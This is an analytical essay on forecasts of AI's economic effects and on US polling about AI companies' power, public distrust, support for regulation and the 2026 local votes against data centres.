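Experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress between 2022 and 2025. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025.

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions that were resolved within a few years. Nobody has a comparable record of forecasting the US economy 25 years ahead. Superforecasters are careful and have done well before, so their forecasts for 2050 deserve some weight, but much less than their forecasts for next year.

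Some of the AI progress in the 2030 scenarios has already happened. By the end of 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This suggests that 39% was too high a probability for the slow scenario. It doesn't rule out slow progress overall, because Karger and colleagues counted an ability only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, and their scenarios also covered robots. In February 2026, LEAP's members gave rapid progress a higher probability than participants in Karger and colleagues' survey did, but the two groups' economic forecasts were much the same.

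Underestimating AI progress may not have distorted the economic forecasts much. If we treat the medians as averages, the economists' forecasts imply that the richest tenth would hold about 74% of wealth in 2050 without rapid progress and 80% with it. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% would then increase the overall forecast for this share from 75% to only about 77%, and reduce the forecast for the labour share from 50% to about 48%. A mistake about how highly capable AI would affect the economy could matter much more.

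Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently. In the rapid scenario, AI is better than people at most tasks by 2030, yet economists expected growth no faster than in the decades after the Second World War. The economists may be right that adoption will be slow, but past growth rates are a poor guide to an economy in which machines can do most of the work, because no such economy has existed.

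Small details of a question can also change what a forecast means. LEAP corrected one of its reports after the framing of a question was misread. Karger and colleagues' scenario question is also easy to misread. It asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best overall match for 2030, so the 14% for rapid progress is the estimated chance that the panel would choose that scenario. The panel could choose it even if AI lacked some of the abilities it describes, and AI could have some of those abilities even if the panel chose another scenario.

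Economists may have underestimated how much the labour share will fall by 2030. The median economist expected a fall of about 1.2 percentage points between 2025 and 2030. By the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, it fell by roughly 0.9 points in the year to the third quarter of 2026 alone. The survey's starting figure may come from a slightly different measure, and one year's fall can reverse. But if the decline continues at that pace, the labour share in 2030 will be lower than the economists expected it to be even with rapid AI progress.

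## What the public says about AI companies' power

Most Americans distrust AI companies, and most think large technology companies already have too much power. People can hold both views without expecting a few companies to dominate the economy or government. Others may be comfortable with the companies' present influence but fear how much they will have in 2040. Pollsters have asked a lot about present influence, less about fears of future concentration, and very little about whether people think such concentration will happen.

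### Distrust of AI companies

The Quinnipiac University Poll surveyed 1,202 US adults from 24 to 27 September 2026 for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. It also found that 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

People can distrust AI executives without being concerned about their power. The same respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%), but "people" could mean criminals as well as executives. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports that Americans worried more about criminals, terrorists and foreign governments using AI to manipulate people than about domestic politicians doing so.

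AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same of protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half gave competing with China that much importance. These answers show support for government control of AI, which a government could exercise regardless of how many companies there were.

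AI companies are much less popular than technology companies in general. In January 2026, Echelon Insights (2026) asked 1,029 likely voters about companies in 13 industries. Favourable views of technology companies outnumbered unfavourable ones by 60 percentage points, but for AI companies, unfavourable views were ahead by 9 points.

By July, 65% of survey respondents in closely fought congressional districts viewed AI companies unfavourably and 23% viewed them favourably, according to Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026). Opinion may have worsened in those six months, but the surveys covered different places, so the change could be smaller than it looks.

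### Present influence over politics

How many people object to AI companies' political influence depends heavily on how the question is worded. In Navigator Research's *Influence on Politics* (2026), 1,000 registered voters surveyed between 23 and 27 April chose up to three industries that they were "most concerned about having too much influence on U.S. politics". Oil and gas came first with 40%, followed by drug and health insurance companies with 35%, technology and AI companies with 34%, and Wall Street with 32%. The margin of error was about three points, so the poll doesn't establish exactly where technology and AI companies rank.

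The polling firm Morning Consult had asked 1,800 registered voters a more direct question in December 2025: "Do you think tech companies have too much influence in Washington?" In that poll, 61% said yes and 19% said no, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026). Much of the gap between 34% and 61% probably comes from the question format. Navigator's survey let voters name only three industries, so a voter who thinks five have too much influence might leave out tech, but could still answer yes to Morning Consult's question.

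Voters polled by Morning Consult were less critical when they had to choose between two interpretations. Asked about a White House dinner with technology executives, 42% said such events gave companies undue influence, and 35% said they let policymakers hear industry's concerns. Many voters also knew little about the executives, and 44% had no opinion of OpenAI's Sam Altman, compared with 18% for Meta's Mark Zuckerberg.

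Navigator's July survey produced a much harsher result, with 65% agreeing that AI chief executives are "part of a corrupt elite who profit off of harmful, addictive products" and use the money to manipulate politics, while 22% preferred a more positive statement. The critical statement combines claims about corruption, addiction, profit and politics, so someone angry only about addictive apps might have chosen it. Democratic polling firms run Navigator, partly to help allies shape their messages. The result is better evidence that such a message appeals to voters than that they hold each of these beliefs.

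Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reports that a large majority also objects to these companies' power in general, with 71% saying they have too much and 2% too little. YouGov surveyed 1,275 adults from 6 to 13 July for the Little Tech Association, a lobby group for smaller technology companies. The group's members would benefit from restrictions on their larger competitors, but the result is in line with Morning Consult's.

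The best evidence that opinion has changed comes from Fox News, which asked voters in both 2019 and June 2026 whether big government or big technology companies were the greater threat to the country's future. In 2019, 58% chose government and 35% chose technology companies. In 2026, 52% of 1,002 registered voters chose technology companies and 47% chose government, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. Donald Trump was president both times, so a change of president can't explain the shift. But some people may have changed their answer because they had become less afraid of government, rather than more afraid of technology companies.

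### Fear of future concentration

Two surveys from autumn 2025 are more relevant to the prediction because their questions covered the consequences of more capable AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents read a description of AI that matches skilled human experts, then judged whether various risks were good reasons not to develop it. "Massive concentration of wealth and power" was a good reason for 63%, about the same share as for AI pursuing its goals in harmful ways (64%) and mass unemployment (61%).

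The respondents then did the same for AI far beyond human ability. About 65% thought that the concentration of power in whoever creates it was a good reason not to develop it, and 66% thought the same of human extinction. Since it would be surprising if people considered these outcomes equally bad, they may have been expressing a general view of whether to build such AI, whichever risk they were asked about. The answers also don't show how likely people thought the risks were, since someone who gave concentrated power a 5% chance could still think it a good reason not to develop such AI.

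*What concerns people about AI?*, a study by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, asked 403 Americans in October 2025 to rate 16 worries separately. Concentration of power ranked fifth, behind misinformation, scams, authoritarian control and job losses. It ranked ahead of people ceding control to AI (7th), inequality (11th) and superintelligence (13th), though many neighbouring ranks were too close to separate with confidence. The study defined the risk as a few individuals, corporations or governments monopolising advanced AI and gaining "disproportionate control over society", so respondents weren't necessarily thinking of companies.

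As in the 2023 survey of voters, people who worried about one problem tended to worry about others. The average correlation between two worries was 0.48, and a single general factor accounted for about half of the variation in answers.

Travis M. also tested whether more information makes people more worried. About half of the participants read a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the rest also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of concentrated power included a scenario in which one company controls a billion AI workers. On a scale from 0 to 4, average worry was only 0.14 points higher among people who read the longer descriptions, a difference that could have been due to chance. This suggests that vivid details don't easily raise such ratings, although the test compared averages across all 16 problems, not for concentrated power alone.

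### What people expect to happen

Pollsters often ask Americans to predict AI's effect on jobs. In Gallup (2026), 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Pollsters also ask about loss of control. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, in which 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI. Pollsters rarely ask comparable questions about a few companies dominating the economy, and the 2023 survey of voters and AI researchers is still the most direct.

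CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that big majorities of 2,064 adults polled in May 2026 thought AI companies were encouraging people to use AI partly to give themselves more power. The finding is about the companies' motives, and these respondents may or may not expect the companies to succeed.

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring expectations. In March, the firm asked 2,716 people about leaders' claim that AI will create economic gains that benefit everyone, and 56% distrusted the claim while 36% trusted it. Many Americans therefore doubt that AI's gains will spread widely, but those gains could go to shareholders in general, or to the rich, without a few companies dominating.

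Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center ran the survey with the most suitable time horizon, asking in late 2023 about AI's effects by 2040. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a Pew Research Center survey that looked 20 years ahead. Pew surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024.

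| Expected effect of AI | Horizon | Public | Experts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good for wealth inequality | 2040 | 37% | 70% | Imagining the Digital Future |
| More harm than good for politics and elections | 2040 | 51% | 67% | Imagining the Digital Future |
| More harm than good for employment opportunities | 2040 | 55% | 43% | Imagining the Digital Future |
| Fewer jobs | 20 years | 64% | 39% | McClain and colleagues |
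| Positive effect on the United States | 20 years | 17% | 56% | McClain and colleagues |

The public was much more pessimistic than experts about AI in general and about its effect on jobs. But experts were nearly twice as likely to expect AI to worsen wealth inequality, and they were also more pessimistic about its effect on politics. Inequality and politics are more closely related to the concentration of economic power than jobs are, so the public's general pessimism about AI doesn't reliably show whether it expects power to concentrate. However, Elon's two groups may have differed partly because of who agreed to answer.

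Experts at universities distrust AI companies about as much as the public does. In Pew's 2024 survey, 60% of them had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts in private business. When Pew asked the public in 2026, 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*. University researchers can thus be enthusiastic about the technology and still distrust the companies.

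There is less evidence from other countries. The German survey of AI perceptions asked whether people expected an elite to influence AI within ten years. The public's average rating was equivalent to 64 on a slider from 0 to 100, so Germans leaned towards expecting it. But an elite influencing AI is a much weaker outcome than companies having extreme influence over the state. The British polls that O'Donovan and colleagues used are less relevant because they asked about the technology's risks and benefits, not who controls it.

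### Differences by party, age and income

Party differences depend on whether a question names billionaires or companies. Navigator's April survey separated Republicans who support Trump's MAGA movement from those who don't, so its Republican figures below are ranges. AIPI, a group that favours AI regulation, asked the question about safety standards in a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June (*AI Toplines*, 2026). The question about speed is from an Economist/YouGov poll of 1,381 registered voters in early October, cited in Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026).

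| View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billionaire CEOs are among the most worrying influences on politics | 65% | 50% | 36–39% | Navigator Research |
| Tech and AI companies are among the most worrying industries | 36% | 32% | 28–34% | Navigator Research |
| Government, not companies, should lead on AI safety standards | 67% | 57% | 61% | AIPI |
| AI is advancing too quickly | 82% | 74% | 59% | Hendrix |

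Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to pick billionaires, but only slightly more likely to pick technology and AI companies. The pattern was similar in Clearer Thinking's study, where conservatives were somewhat less worried about AI causing inequality (a correlation of −0.22) but not noticeably less worried about it concentrating power. A politician who wants support from both parties would probably do better to talk about the power of a few companies than about the wealth of their owners.

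Young adults use AI more than older people, but their trust in it is falling quickly. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in AI fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, while the share with none rose from 29% to 41%. In AP-NORC's survey, people under 30 were more concerned about the pace of AI than people over 60. But in Fox News' June poll, voters under 30 were less opposed to data centres in their area than older voters were.

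The polls offer much less information about income. Travis M. found that neither household income nor social class predicted how worried people were about AI overall. With only 403 participants, the study could easily have missed a small difference.

Knowledge of AI seems to matter more, but that depends on how researchers measure it. The Future of Life Institute's survey tested people on what AI can already do. Among those who scored highly, 75% thought concentrated power was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored poorly. Travis M. asked people to rate their own knowledge and found no relationship between their ratings and how worried they were. Both results can be right, because people in the Institute's survey who claimed advanced knowledge held views similar to those of low scorers.

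### Support for limiting the companies

In a Verasight survey of 1,690 American adults, 69% supported forcing AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a public wealth fund, an idea from a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, notes objections about property rights and investment, and warns that the question's wording may have affected the answers.

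Small changes in wording have large effects in polls about AI. In mid-September, 55% of Americans told CBS News and YouGov that AI companies should stop or slow down development. A week later, 77% gave a similar answer when Quinnipiac described the delay as lasting until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. Verasight might have found far less than 69% support if its question had mentioned falling share prices in people's pension funds.

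A public fund would also do little to reduce the companies' power over customers. If a hypothetical AI monopoly made $100 billion a year in profit, a fund that owned half its shares would be entitled to $50 billion. If competitors then reduced the monopoly's profit to $20 billion, the fund's share would fall to $10 billion. Customers would benefit from lower prices, but the government would have a reason to protect the monopoly because the fund would lose $40 billion a year.

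Support for competition policy is broad but less firm than it looks. In the Little Tech Association's poll, 68% wanted state and federal agencies to use existing antitrust laws against technology companies, 3% were opposed, and 29% took neither side. People without a clear opinion on antitrust could turn against it if companies convinced them that breaking them up would make their favourite products worse or help China.

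In a March survey of 6,594 people by Blue Rose Research, 55% said that technology companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should pay for the jobs it eliminates, while 24% preferred to let them earn whatever the market allows. Even people who voted for Trump in 2024 preferred the first option, by 46% to 30%. But that option combined a limit on profits with compensation for workers, and the compensation may have attracted most of the support.

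Americans want the government to control AI companies even though they don't trust it to do the job well. Voters polled by AIPI preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Yet in Pew's 2026 survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 59% who had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. In the Little Tech Association's poll, nearly half trusted no institution to manage AI. People may still prefer the government because they can vote it out. The low trust suggests that support for strict regulation could shrink once a particular agency or president was in charge of it.

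### How much it matters to voters

Large majorities can oppose the companies without voting on the issue. In September 2026, a poll of 1,502 registered voters found that both Democrats and Republicans wanted the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The poll was commissioned by an organisation that had reason to want a higher ranking, since its founder, Alex Bores, had lost the Manhattan primary partly because of the industry's efforts.

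Blue Rose Research similarly ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, though AI's importance had risen more than that of any other issue in the previous year. In AIPI's survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue. Only part of this modest interest can be about corporate power. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24% about blackouts and 21% about job losses, so at most 26% were most concerned about anything else, including the companies' power.

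When Fox News asked voters in June how they felt about AI, 5% mentioned jobs and 3% the potential for abuse. The summary of their answers has no category for the power of AI companies. Like the AI researchers who named their greatest worry, people seem to consider corporate power a serious concern when someone raises it, but seem rarely to think of it themselves.

Some evidence suggests that politicians could make AI companies' power a stronger issue. Blue Rose Research tested more than 1,000 political videos in survey experiments between January 2025 and March 2026. Videos with a populist message about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. One accused large corporations of planning to fire everyone and keep the profits, but it also promised guaranteed jobs, healthcare and housing. The experiments don't show how much of the effect came from hostility to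 the companies, or whether it would last until election day.

The 2026 campaigns are weak evidence of public opinion either way. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the industry's spending made AI more visible to voters. But Bores and the winner of the Manhattan primary had both campaigned on AI safety, so voters who disliked the industry had no obvious way to show it by choosing between them.

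### The votes on data centres

The clearest evidence of how people act comes from 3 November 2026, when they voted on local measures to restrict data centres. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, and the industry lost nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. The results fit Fox News' June poll, in which 67% of voters opposed data centres in their area, including 43% who strongly opposed them.

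Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) that the opponents' main reasons were utility bills, water use and air pollution. Those reasons would apply equally to a data centre owned by a small start-up. Some voters may have wanted to punish large technology companies, but the results can't show how many. The measures were probably most common in places where residents were already angry, so the industry might have done better in a national vote.

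The votes do show that people will act against the AI industry when it imposes costs on them directly. People see a higher electricity bill every month, but an AI monopoly's effect on prices or legislation is hard to see. If the effects of AI companies' market power became as visible, voters might respond in the same way.

Local bans on new data centres could even increase concentration. If new data centres become harder to build, existing ones become more valuable, and five companies already own most of the world's AI computing power. The bans would hurt those companies too, because they want to expand, but a newcomer with no data centres would have to rent computing power from them, probably at a higher price.
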